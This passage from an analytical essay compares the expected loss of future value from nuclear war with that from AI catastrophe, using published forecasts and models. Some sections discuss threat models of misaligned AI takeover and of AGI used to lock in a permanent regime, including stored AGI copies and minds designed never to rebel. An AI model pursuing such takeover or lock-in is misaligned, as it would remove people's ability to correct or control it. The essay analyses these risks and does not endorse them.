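| 76% | 5% lower | 9.75% |
| 72% | 10% lower | 19% |

A negative d means that the war improves the future. In the second row, extra time cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 12%, which raises expected value by a tenth and more than makes up for slightly worse values. Eliminating the 20% risk entirely would raise expected value by 25%. The maximum gain would be only 11% if the risk without a war were 10%, but 100% if it were 50%. People who think AI will probably end in disaster therefore have the strongest reason to expect a low or negative d, while people who think it fairly safe have hardly any.

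Small changes in culture could also have a large effect on quality. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a model in which the value of the future is the product of how well people handle several separate challenges, such as sharing out resources in space. If there are five challenges and people do 2% worse on each, the future is almost 10% less valuable (0.98^5 is about 0.90). Improvements would multiply in the same way.

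The danger from AI also reduces the amount that a war can destroy. If a future without an AI catastrophe is worth 100, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of that value, the expected value of the future without a war is 80. A war with an L_n of 10% then destroys 8, while an AI catastrophe that kills everyone destroys 100. The AI catastrophe is therefore 12.5 times as bad as the war, rather than 10 times, the ratio of the two loss shares. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, it is about 11 times as bad. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about d.

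MacAskill similarly argues that a world that comes close to disaster is probably one in which people cooperate badly, so its future is likely to be less valuable than average even if it avoids the disaster. The same is probably true of a world on the edge of nuclear war. That would make preventing the war less valuable, but it would not change d if the value of the future were lower by the same proportion with and without the war.

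### What range of d the arguments support

None of these writers gives a figure for d, so any range is a judgement. If OscarD is right that values would be about as good as today's, and a collapse gives people a little more time to prepare for AI, d could be around −5%. If Shulman is right, and a war raises the chance of permanent dictatorship from 10% to 28%, the chance of a free future falls from 90% to 72%. That makes d 20%, assuming the dictatorship is worth almost nothing. A range from −5% to 20% seems reasonable, with the most likely values between 5% and 10%, because a war could damage politics in more ways than it could improve it.

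With e = 0.1% and r = 95%, this range of d gives an L_n between 0.35% and 24%. The choice of d therefore matters about as much as the choice of r, and the evidence for d is worse. For r, researchers can at least study how industry began and how much coal is left, but nobody has seen a society lose most of its people, rebuild, and then invent advanced AI.

The date of the war matters too. If it happened when several countries were close to building advanced AI, the winners or the bystanders might soon be able to make their rule permanent, and d would be near the top of the range. If the war caused a collapse that delayed AI by several centuries, even a cruel government would probably fall before anyone could build the technology to preserve it.

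## How much an AI catastrophe would destroy

Comparisons usually put L_a, the loss share of an AI catastrophe, at 100%, because they assume that everyone dies and nothing of value comes afterwards. But some AI catastrophes would leave people alive, and others would leave a civilisation of machines. The loss share then depends on how good the remaining world is compared with the one people would otherwise have had:

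L = 1 − (value of the future after the catastrophe ÷ expected value of the future without it)

If people would on average have made a future worth 10, and the future after the catastrophe is worth 2, the catastrophe removes 80%.

### If everyone dies

Suppose terrorists use AI to design a pathogen that kills every human, and the machines stop because nobody is left to run the power stations. Humanity has no successor, so L is 100% by the usual convention. But the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if most other mammals survived, some species would more likely than not build a new civilisation in that time. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Together, these guesses imply at most about a 25% chance that nobody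 replaces us. If the replacements would do as well as we would, human extinction would destroy at most about a quarter of the value that the convention counts as lost.

An AI that took over and spread through space could be worse, because it would also use up the resources those replacements needed. If it did nothing worthwhile with those resources and left no room for anyone else, it would destroy four times as much value as the pathogen, a loss share of 400% on a scale that sets extinction at 100%. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell of Forethought, suggests a way to avoid losses above 100%, which is to set zero at a world in which an AI without feelings has spread through space in pursuit of something worthless, such as making paperclips. On that scale, the takeover destroys 100% of the value and the pathogen 25%.

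Moving the zero also changes L_n, the loss share of nuclear war. L_n was 9.8% in the earlier example, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction, a 95% chance of recovery and a recovered world 5% worse. If extinction and permanent collapse each remove only 25% of future value, L_n falls to 6.0%, and the worthless takeover is about 17 times as bad as the war instead of ten times. The 25% figure depends on guesses about future evolution or aliens that nobody can test. If the replacements for humanity would achieve nothing of value, the original figures apply.

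An AI that killed everyone would probably then build its own civilisation, whose value would depend on the machines' goals and whether they were conscious. If only conscious beings matter and the machines were not conscious, L would be 100%. MacAskill and Trammell think that from many moral perspectives a takeover by misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. They use a scale on which 100 is the best feasible future, meaning one better than 99.99% of those we might expect, and call a future near-worthless if it is within 0.1 points of zero. If people would on average have achieved 10 points, a near-worthless takeover would have an L of at least 99%.

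L is much lower only if the machines would do about as well as people. If nearly all value lies in a few excellent futures, and people have a 10% chance of reaching one while an AI civilisation has a 5% chance, L is 50%. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers would expect the machines to do worse than people. He points out that this is a judgement about the quality of a civilisation, like judging whether American or Chinese dominance would be better for the world. People who say nobody can judge between American and Chinese dominance have no obvious grounds for judging between people and machines.

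Developers might lower L_a even if they could not lower the probability of a takeover. According to Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill suggests giving AI a good moral character, partly because an AI that took over would then be more likely to build a good civilisation. If the chance of a takeover is 5%, cutting L_a from 100% to 90% preserves 0.5% of future value, as much as cutting the chance to 4.5% with L_a still at 100%.

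### If people survive without power

Suppose an AI leaves the solar system to people, takes everything beyond it, and makes nothing of value there. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, L is almost 100%. But if value has an upper limit, and a happy society around one star could come close to it, L is near zero.

MacAskill and Guive Assadi discuss such limits in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people. Intuitively, they say, no future is so good that we should give up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But this implies only that the utopia is worth at least a thousandth of the best future. They also argue against an upper limit, because it would make the good that an action does today depend on how many people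 had already lived well, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations, which seems absurd.

The people in the utopia are free, whereas people under an AI's control could not make it keep treating them well. For anyone who thinks more good lives are always better, L is close to 100% however well the AI treats people. For those who doubt this, most of the loss comes from the risk that the AI stops treating people well.

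A human dictator with the same power could produce almost any future, so L could be almost anything. The argument for a low figure is that a person can enjoy only so many luxuries, so someone who owned galaxies would soon run out of selfish uses for them. Even a weak wish to do good would then determine how they spent nearly all their wealth. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes have no natural limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. A ruler might also spend the surplus on endless temples to a favourite god, or avoid hearing any argument that could change their mind.

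MacAskill thinks people who become world dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. That seems right, given what it usually takes to seize power, and it suggests that the average dictator would do much worse than a free society. If the chance of an excellent future were 10% under a free society and 2% under the average dictator, L would be 80%, provided the dictatorship lasted.

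### How AI could make a regime permanent

Past regimes ended because rulers died, their successors had different goals, and rivals or new inventions disrupted the rulers' plans. The Forethought essay on persistence describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking, could remove each of these causes.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of society is locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for it than before. A locked-in society can still change, but only within a narrow range. To lock in a constitution, a government that dominates the world would train an AGI to understand the document and give it the goal of enforcing it. The government would make sure every military and police robot obeyed the constitution and deferred to the AGI when the text was unclear.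 It would store copies of the AGI in many places so no accident or attack could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, officials or other machines could reload the original and check that the copies still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court had to interpret the Constitution.

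The ruler might not die either. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, or train an AI to imitate him closely, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Most future minds will probably be digital, and their makers will choose their desires, so a dictator could design citizens who never wish to rebel and might need no secret police. A free society could do similar damage by designing every new mind to share the moral beliefs of its time. People might also alter their own minds, and a zealot could choose to become unable to doubt.

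Outside disruption would also decline. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was little left to invent, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. A political order could also become permanent among rival powers if defending territory were much easier than attacking it. MacAskill thinks this may be true of star systems because they are so far apart. Whoever settled them first could then hold them indefinitely. Permanence does not require a dictator, since two countries might also build AGI to enforce a treaty between them.

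### Whether the effects would fade

The usual objection is that many rulers have meant their order to last forever and failed, and that the effects of almost everything except extinction fade in time. MacAskill answers that past change is weak evidence of future change when its causes may disappear, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

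It is less clear that AGI would hold its goals as firmly as the argument requires. An AGI that keeps learning could come to understand a word such as "freedom" differently, and so change what it enforces without breaking any rule. Checking it against the original copy would catch some of this drift, but the original might have to reinterpret its own goals to judge events that its makers never imagined.

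L depends heavily on whether a regime is permanent. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each century lasts a hundred centuries on average, which is 1% of a future lasting a million years. If it removes 80% of value while it lasts and nothing afterwards, L is about 0.8%. If there is also a 30% chance that it can never fall, L is about 25%, nearly all of it from the case where the regime is permanent. So L for a new dictatorship is roughly the chance that it is permanent multiplied by the share of value it removes.

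Brobin objects that MacAskill gives no argument for his claim that events this century will have predictable, as well as lasting, effects on the future's value. This is a fair criticism of much of the essay, since a lasting division of space among countries could turn out well or badly. It is less fair about dictatorship, because the character of people who seize power is a reason to expect a bad outcome.

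If we can never predict how good a surviving civilisation will be, then an AI takeover that kills everyone has an expected loss share of zero, because the AI civilisation would survive. In the nuclear war example, the loss from a worse world after recovery would also be zero, but extinction and permanent collapse would still give an expected loss share of about 5%. Someone who held this view consistently would therefore worry more about the war than the takeover. Hardly anyone who fears AI takeover accepts this, which suggests that they do believe some predictions about how good a civilisation will be.

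### Whether futures are either worthless or near-best

A partial lock-in would leave a good future a few percent worse than it might have been. It could come from a flawed treaty that AI enforces forever, or from bad laws about the rights of digital minds. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue against the view that such losses hardly matter. Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, ignores these losses. The rule would be a good one if what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy were true. This is the claim that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or very good, and that nothing we do can move the future out of these two groups. Every loss share would then be close to 0% or 100%.

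To test Maxipok, they divide the value of an action x into two parts, compared with a baseline b in which one wastes the time or money:

change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

Here P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid one. The term with P_x − P_b is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from making survival more likely. The term with K_x − K_b is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the surviving future better or worse. The strong world government described earlier raises P from 99% to 100% but lowers K from 100 to 95. Its existential impact is 0.01 × 100, or +1, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5, so expected value falls by 4. The government would be worth having only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of extinction risk.

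One defence of Dichotomy is that any society good enough to reach 1% of possible value would keep improving until it reached, say, 90%. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator would not be drawn toward such improvement. Another defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a civilisation either finds it or achieves next to nothing. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests such extremes may exist. On the other hand, perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi take no position on this defence, but argue that it would not establish Dichotomy anyway. If groups with different values divided up space, and those who found the best use held a third of it, the future would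 be worth about a third of the maximum. They add that someone unsure whether futures cluster at the two extremes should give some probability to those in between, because averaging a clustered distribution with a spread-out one leaves some probability there.

Defenders of Maxipok reply that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so one case in which it fails does not refute it. Critics need to show that another rule would usually lead to better decisions. Governments can also agree on Maxipok more easily, since the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to destroy the world but would not agree on which values to make permanent. Some defenders hold only a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most harmful lock-ins would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, L is above 90% for most harmful lock-ins, and a 5% loss is unusual.

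The defenders have a good point about practical rules, and MacAskill and Assadi do not show in detail that people who tried to improve lock-ins would succeed. But a scale of losses can include a 5% loss however rare such losses are. The weaker claim is about lock-in, so it gives no reason to round the loss from a survivable nuclear war down to zero.

### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill estimates the future's expected value by multiplying S (surviving), the chance of avoiding near-total loss this century, by F (flourishing), the average quality of the futures that avoid it. He takes S as 80% and F as 10% of the best feasible future, so the expected value is 8% of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future the best feasible one, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36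 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

The factor falls from 36 to 1.9 if S is 65% and F is 50%, and rises to 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%. It also compares only the sizes of the two problems, not what anyone could achieve by working on them. MacAskill and Trammell concede that their case is weakest here, since nobody has shown how to raise F and many of the possible ways to do so need international agreement. The best feasible future is almost out of reach by definition, so few people would expect to gain more than a small fraction of the 72 points.

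A low F, like the size of the future, cancels out of the comparison when both catastrophes only subtract value. It matters when the world after a catastrophe could be better than the one people would have made. If an AI civilisation achieves 5% of the best feasible future, L is 50% when people would have achieved 10%, and 90% when they would have achieved 50%. Those most pessimistic about what people will do with the future should therefore put L_a lowest, unless they are equally pessimistic about what AI would do with it.

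MacAskill and Trammell also give a numerical example of the idea that the worlds most exposed to catastrophe are probably the worst run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But 95% of catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the future a catastrophe destroys is worth on average only 1.9% of the best, about a fifth of the simple estimate. They acknowledge a reason to expect the opposite, though they find it less persuasive. If a given amount of computing can produce far more intelligence than we now know how to get from it, AI is more dangerous, but a good future could also contain far more of value. If nuclear wars also happen mainly in badly run worlds, the ratio between the two dangers may hardly change.

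### Futures worse than extinction

An AI or a dictator might create so much suffering that it would have been better if everyone had died, in which case the loss share exceeds 100%. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the whole solar system's resources are used to keep a huge number of beings in excruciating pain for very long lives. Making such a hell ten times as large seems to make it about ten times as bad, though a wonderful society ten times as large may not seem ten times as good. They conclude that there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be.

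This is a problem for anyone who believes that value has an upper limit that one happy solar system could nearly reach. Filling all 10^22 star systems with suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good, so even a one in 10^22 chance of this would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi take that as a reason to doubt the upper limit, and it is hard to believe that so small a chance should decide whether survival is good. It seems reasonable to think such futures unlikely, because few beings would live like this for long if they could end their own lives. But a ruler could prevent suicide, and someone might create suffering to threaten those who care about it. MacAskill expects missed chances to do good to be more common than great evils, and he roughly estimates that suffering deserves about four to ten times the weight of happiness.

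Suppose the future would be worth 100 without an AI catastrophe, and that a catastrophe has a 95% chance of leaving a world worth 0 and a 5% chance of leaving one worth −400. The −400 assumes that suffering is as widespread as happiness would have been, and that suffering is given four times the weight of happiness. The average value after a catastrophe is then −20, which is 120 less than without one, so L is 120%.

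The same futures could come about without an AI catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance of a world worth −400 in any case, and a 90% chance of one worth 100, the expected value of the future is 50. A nuclear war that raised the chance of the terrible world from 10% to 11% would lower the expected value to 45, a loss share of 10%. If the chance were already 20%, the expected value would be zero, and no loss could be expressed as a fraction of it. Above 20%, the future would be worth less than nothing, and extinction would count as a gain. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive, and loss shares need the same assumption. Anyone who doubts it can still compare the two dangers by subtracting one expected value from another and stating the loss in points.

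### An average loss share

Some AI disasters would kill many people and then end, for example if engineers regained control of a system that had attacked power grids and hospitals. The formula for L_n applies here too. An AI-designed pandemic would leave buildings and machines intact, so recovery would be more likely than after a nuclear war. With a 0.1% chance of extinction, a 99% chance of recovery and a recovered world 3% worse, L is about 4%. The disaster might also do some lasting good. If people learn narrow lessons from disasters, as Beckstead thinks, they would learn about AI from this one. If that cut the later risk of catastrophe from 20% to 16%, the future of a recovered world would be worth 5% more. This gain would slightly outweigh the losses, making L about −0.7%. Governments might instead respond by giving a few officials control of all advanced AI, which would make a permanent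 dictatorship easier to establish.

L_a is an average over all these outcomes, so it depends on how likely each one is once an AI catastrophe has happened. The figures below are invented and leave out replacement civilisations and futures worse than extinction.

| Outcome | What its loss share mainly depends on | L | Share of AI catastrophes | Contribution to L_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, no successor | Whether anyone would replace us | 100% | 10% | 10 |
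| Extinction, AI civilisation | What the machines value and whether they are conscious | 80% | 30% | 24 |
| People alive but powerless | Whether value grows with resources | 90% | 20% | 18 |
| Permanent human dictatorship | The ruler's aims | 80% | 20% | 16 |
| Partial lock-in | How long it lasts | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Disaster, then recovery | How well people rebuild and what they learn | 4% | 10% | 0.4 |

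The total loss is about 69%, or seven times the 9.8% in the nuclear war example. If one in twenty permanent dictatorships produced a world worth −400, the total would rise to 73%.

The last two rows add almost nothing to the total but make up a fifth of the cases. Without them, L_a is 85%. For someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of an outcome in the first four rows, the expected loss is therefore 10% times 85%, or 8.5% of future value. The chance of an outcome in any of the six rows is then 12.5%, and multiplying that by the six-row L_a of 69% gives nearly the same loss, 8.6%. Multiplying 10% by 69% would understate the loss, and treating all six rows as total losses would overstate it by almost half.

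## Published estimates that put both risks in one unit

Comparing expected losses also requires the probability of each catastrophe. Published probabilities for nuclear war and AI seldom describe the same kind of event. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed nuclear experts in 2024, and their median estimate was also 5%, but for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. If such a war removed 1% of future value on average, the expected loss would be 0.05% of future value, a hundredth of the loss from a 5% chance of extinction.

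### What each figure counts

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 10% from AI and about 0.1% from nuclear war. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, which implies that about one such war in fifty would be an existential catastrophe. His 0.1% does not include wars that would leave the future 5% worse. He treats that kind of damage separately, as something that raises other risks.

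Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast catastrophe and extinction separately. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The participants were specialists in each danger and "superforecasters", who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests. Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The table gives the median probabilities for the period to 2100.

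| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills at least 10% of people | 4% | 8% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction through AI about five times as likely as extinction through nuclear war. Which danger ranks first therefore depends on the outcome being compared. Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures suggests that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction according to the superforecasters, and about 7% according to the specialists. Both numbers are higher than the evidence about survivors supports, though the ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one person believes. The tournament also can't show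 how either danger compares with pandemics. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo 2025), the main tournament had no questions about extinction from pathogens because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

Tamay, in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, describes a series of questions on the prediction site Metaculus in which a catastrophe is again a loss of at least 10% of the population, but the worse category is "near-extinction", a loss of 95%. That would leave about 400 million people, enough for humanity to continue in most of the scenarios that Rodriguez examined. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give near-extinction from nuclear war a probability of 1% and extinction a probability close to zero.

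Mixing sources can therefore produce very different ratios. Ord's 10% for AI is two and a half times the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear catastrophe, but a hundred times his own figure for nuclear war. Comparing the figures requires multiplying each one by the loss share of the event it describes. If the war in the tournament's first row removed 9.8% of future value, as in the earlier worked example, the superforecasters' 4% would give an expected loss of 0.39%, almost the same as their 0.38% for extinction through AI, which has a loss share of 100%. The specialists' figures would give expected losses of 0.8% for nuclear war and 3% for AI. These calculations leave out AI takeovers that people survive, so they probably understate the loss from AI.

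### Estimates of extinction alone

Vasco Grilo estimates the extinction risk from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year (5.93 × 10⁻¹²). An AI extinction risk of 10⁻⁵ a year, or 1 in 100,000, would be about 1.7 million times as large.

He combines two estimates. One is a prior, a starting estimate made before looking at nuclear weapons in particular. It comes from historical data on how many people wars have killed, and gives any war a 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance per year of causing extinction. The other follows the steps by which a nuclear war might do it:

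- a 1.31% chance per year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war
- a 4.22% chance that this leads to a world that cannot grow enough food
- a one-in-a-million chance that the food shortage ends in extinction

Multiplying these gives 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. Grilo then takes the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product.

That last step matters a great deal, because the ordinary average of the two numbers is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 47 times the geometric mean. The ordinary average is the right one for someone who thinks each method has an even chance of being correct, since the expected loss is then the average of the two methods' losses. The one-in-a-million figure is also a guess, which Grilo says he included to allow for the possibility that his model is wrong.

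One critic objected that giving even a little weight to more pessimistic models would raise the result enormously. If there is a 1% chance that a better model would show both a 0.5% annual risk of full-scale war and a 0.1% chance that such a war kills everyone, that possibility alone contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the annual extinction risk, more than 8,000 times Grilo's figure. Grilo replied that there are infinitely many orders of magnitude between zero and any tiny number, so a very low best guess is compatible with great uncertainty. That is true, but expected loss depends on the average, and a small chance of a much higher risk raises the average.

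*Can a war cause human extinction*, by Grilo, challenges Stephen Clare's estimate of a 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century. In a reply, Clare conceded that his estimate was probably too high, but thought Grilo's was so "infinitesimally small" that something must have gone wrong. He questioned the use of historical war data and the choice to measure the share of people killed per year instead of per war. Measuring per year probably lowers the estimate, since it divides a long war into several smaller events. Clare's original figure was more than a billion times Grilo's prior. Since two careful people can differ by that much, three significant figures imply far more precision than the evidence allows.

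Grilo's comparison depends heavily on whether it counts losses short of extinction. His estimates imply a chance of about 0.055% a year that a nuclear war breaks out and causes a global food shortage (1.31% × 4.22%). If such a war removed 5% of future value, the expected loss would be 0.0028% a year, nearly three times the loss from a 10⁻⁵ annual risk of extinction through AI. When only extinction counts, the AI risk is 1.7 million times the nuclear risk. If the war removed only 1% of future value, the AI risk would be about twice the nuclear risk.

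In the discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, Grilo answered a similar objection by saying that extinction figures also miss most of the existential risk from AI. That is a fair reply, since an AI takeover might leave people alive, and counting such outcomes would raise the AI side of the comparison. He also accepted that the indirect effects of nuclear war make work on the two dangers more similar in value than extinction figures suggest. The ratio he used there was 59.8 million, which corresponds to an AI extinction risk of about 0.035% a year if the nuclear figure is unchanged. Grilo's earlier *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (2022) drew on Metaculus forecasts and on guesses by him and Rodriguez, and gave AI about the same relative importance as Ord does.

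### A model that counts lost future value

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, measure both dangers in the unit used here, the share of the future that a catastrophe removes. They wanted to find out whether donors should fund research on the safety of artificial general intelligence or *resilient foods*, which people could produce with little sunlight. These include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria fed on natural gas.

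They built two versions of the model. The survey version uses David Denkenberger's inputs and the answers to a questionnaire, and the other uses the inputs of Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In both versions, a computer draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times to produce a range of results.

The questionnaire came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group that studies resilient foods and with which most of the paper's authors were associated. It came close to asking for L_n directly, since it asked how much a war between the United States and Russia involving thousands of nuclear weapons would reduce humanity's potential. Respondents were to consider extinction, failure to recover, and worse values, including those built into AI.

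ALLFED sent the questionnaire to 32 researchers and received eight replies. Two respondents were co-authors of the paper, and four were affiliated with ALLFED, counting any co-authors who worked with the group. The average answer was 42%, and the model used a range from 1% to 90%. Sandberg's inputs average 7% and range from 5% to 10%. Denkenberger and colleagues also cite 30% from 80,000 Hours, taken from an archived copy of a 2016 page.

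The average is a weak estimate because the eight answers range so widely. If the four people affiliated with ALLFED gave 60% on average, the other four gave 24%. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that members of the group would probably overestimate the damage. The average is also hard to reconcile with the evidence on recovery and values. Even the most unfavourable inputs suggested in earlier sections (a 1% chance of extinction, an 80% chance of recovery and a recovered world 20% worse) give an L_n of about 37%. A 95% chance of recovery and a recovered world about 2% worse are enough to produce Sandberg's 7%.

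The survey version starts its estimate of the probability of war from a study by Barrett and colleagues of *inadvertent* war, in which one country attacks because it wrongly believes that it is under attack. Denkenberger and colleagues express the study's range, 0.02% to 7% a year, as a beta distribution, which describes an uncertain probability with two numbers, a and b. Its average is a ÷ (a + b). With a at 0.61 and b at 30.19, the average is about 2% a year. Each year without a war adds one to b, so after the 47 years from 1975 to 2022, b is 77.19 and the average falls to about 0.8%.

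They then keep updating for future years without war, which lowers the average over the period they study to about 0.6% a year. Sandberg's version starts from an assumption of ignorance and 77 years without nuclear war, and gives about 0.5%. Denkenberger and colleagues regard the survey version as conservative because it leaves out deliberate attacks, accidental explosions and wars involving China. Yet 0.6% a year comes to about 37% by 2100, nine times the superforecasters' figure for any nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity.

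The AI half of the model treats a catastrophe as the loss of everything and estimates its probability in two ways. One multiplies the total existential risk over the next century, 16% on average, by the share of that risk that comes from AI, 26% on average, which gives about 4.2%. The other estimates the AI risk directly, at 8%. The model gives two-thirds of the weight to the product and one-third to the direct estimate, so the expected loss is

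⅔ × 4.2% + ⅓ × 8% ≈ 5.4%

Denkenberger and colleagues justify the 26% by saying that many researchers think AI is the dominant existential risk, but a quarter of the total is a small share for a dominant risk. AI accounts for about 60% of the total in Ord's figures, and using that share would raise the product to nearly 10%.

### A century of each danger

The inputs from Denkenberger and colleagues are enough to compare total losses over a century, though they do not make that comparison themselves. At 0.6% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a hundred years is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or 45%. Multiplying that by a loss share of 42% gives an expected loss of 19% of the future. At 0.5% a year, the chance of war is 39%, and Sandberg's loss share of 7% gives an expected loss of about 3%. The table repeats the calculation for other loss shares, and each result can be compared with the 5.4%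 expected loss from AI.

| Loss share of nuclear war | Where it comes from | Loss at 0.6% a year | Loss at 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | Survey | 19% | 17% |
| 30% | 80,000 Hours, 2016 | 14% | 12% |
| 9.8% | Earlier worked example | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 7% | Sandberg | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| 2% | Implied by Ord's figures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Lowering the probability of war from 0.6% to 0.5% makes little difference in any row, but changing the loss share moves nuclear war from more than three times as bad as AI to a sixth as bad. The two dangers are equal when L_n is about 12% if the probability of war is 0.6%, or about 14% if it is 0.5%. If the AI risk were 10%, as Ord estimates, L_n would have to be about 22% for them to be equal.

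The 19% is slightly too high even with the survey's inputs. The model lowers the probability of war after every peaceful year, and doing so for a whole century gives about a 40% chance of war and a loss of about 17%. The difference does not affect the ranking.

### Whether the 19% fits the paper's other inputs

The same paper puts the average total existential risk over the next century at 16%. If about 4 points of that come from AI, 12 remain for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and everything else, so a 19% loss of the future from nuclear war alone is surprising.

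The two numbers do not strictly contradict each other, because existential risk includes only events that destroy most of the future's value. If every nuclear war left the future 42% less valuable, none would count as existential under a 50% threshold, and the 16% would include none of the 19%. But the survey's respondents were thinking partly of extinction and permanent collapse, which do count. Some of the loss might also come from wars that lead to worse AI, and that part would overlap with the AI risk.

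The paper's treatment of smaller food crises makes this explanation less convincing. The survey version gives a 3% annual chance of a sudden 10% fall in the world's food output, and the average respondent thought such an event would remove 13% of the future. At least one is almost certain over a century, so the expected loss is about 12%. Adding the loss from nuclear war gives 31%, although this counts some of the loss twice because a food crisis might cause a nuclear war. One of the survey's examples was the volcanic eruption behind the "year without a summer" in 1816. That crisis did not stop the industrial revolution from spreading, so it would be strange if one of the same size now removed an eighth of humanity's future. Sandberg's figure for the same events is 0.03%.

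The inputs probably conflict because they come from different people. Denkenberger and colleagues chose a total risk that agrees with Ord's, but combined it with a nuclear loss 190 times Ord's 0.1%. The higher probability of war (45% against 5%) accounts for about a factor of nine, and the higher loss share (42% against 2%) for a factor of 21. The paper also describes AI as the more important danger, which is true on Sandberg's inputs but not on the survey's.

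### What it costs to reduce each risk

Denkenberger and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much good a dollar would do, and a dollar can do more good against a smaller danger. With Sandberg's inputs, nuclear war removes an average of 0.035% of the future each year (0.5% × 7%). He assumes that research and planning would prevent a fifth of that loss, or 0.007% a year, and that the preparations would stay useful for about 75 years, saving about 0.5% in all. At a cost of $40 million, that is about 0.013% of the future per million dollars.

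The survey's inputs give 0.019% per million from nuclear war alone. The two versions give similar results even though their loss shares differ by a factor of six, because the survey version assumes that preparations cost twice as much and last only 20 years. Since these differences happen to offset each other, the agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence than it looks.

The AI model is based on the assumptions that about 500 safety researchers will be at work by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each extra researcher would therefore prevent 0.006% of them on average. The model raises this figure by 40% because the first additional researchers help most, then multiplies it by 2.3 because people who join a field tend to bring in others. A researcher's career costs $6 million. By this estimate, if donors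 have already spent $3 billion, each additional million dollars would save between 0.000002% and 0.001% of the future's value.

Both halves of the model assume that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Donors had spent less than $1 million on resilient foods, so the next dollar would do far more good there than in a field expected to receive billions. The table shows how many times as much good resilient foods do as AI safety, and the model's estimate of the probability that they do more good.

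| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times, 98% | 100 times, 99% |
| Average of the first $100 million | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% | 3–4 times, 93% |

These percentages are the share of the model's runs in which resilient foods came out ahead. They depend on the model's structure being right, and Denkenberger and colleagues say their real confidence is much lower.

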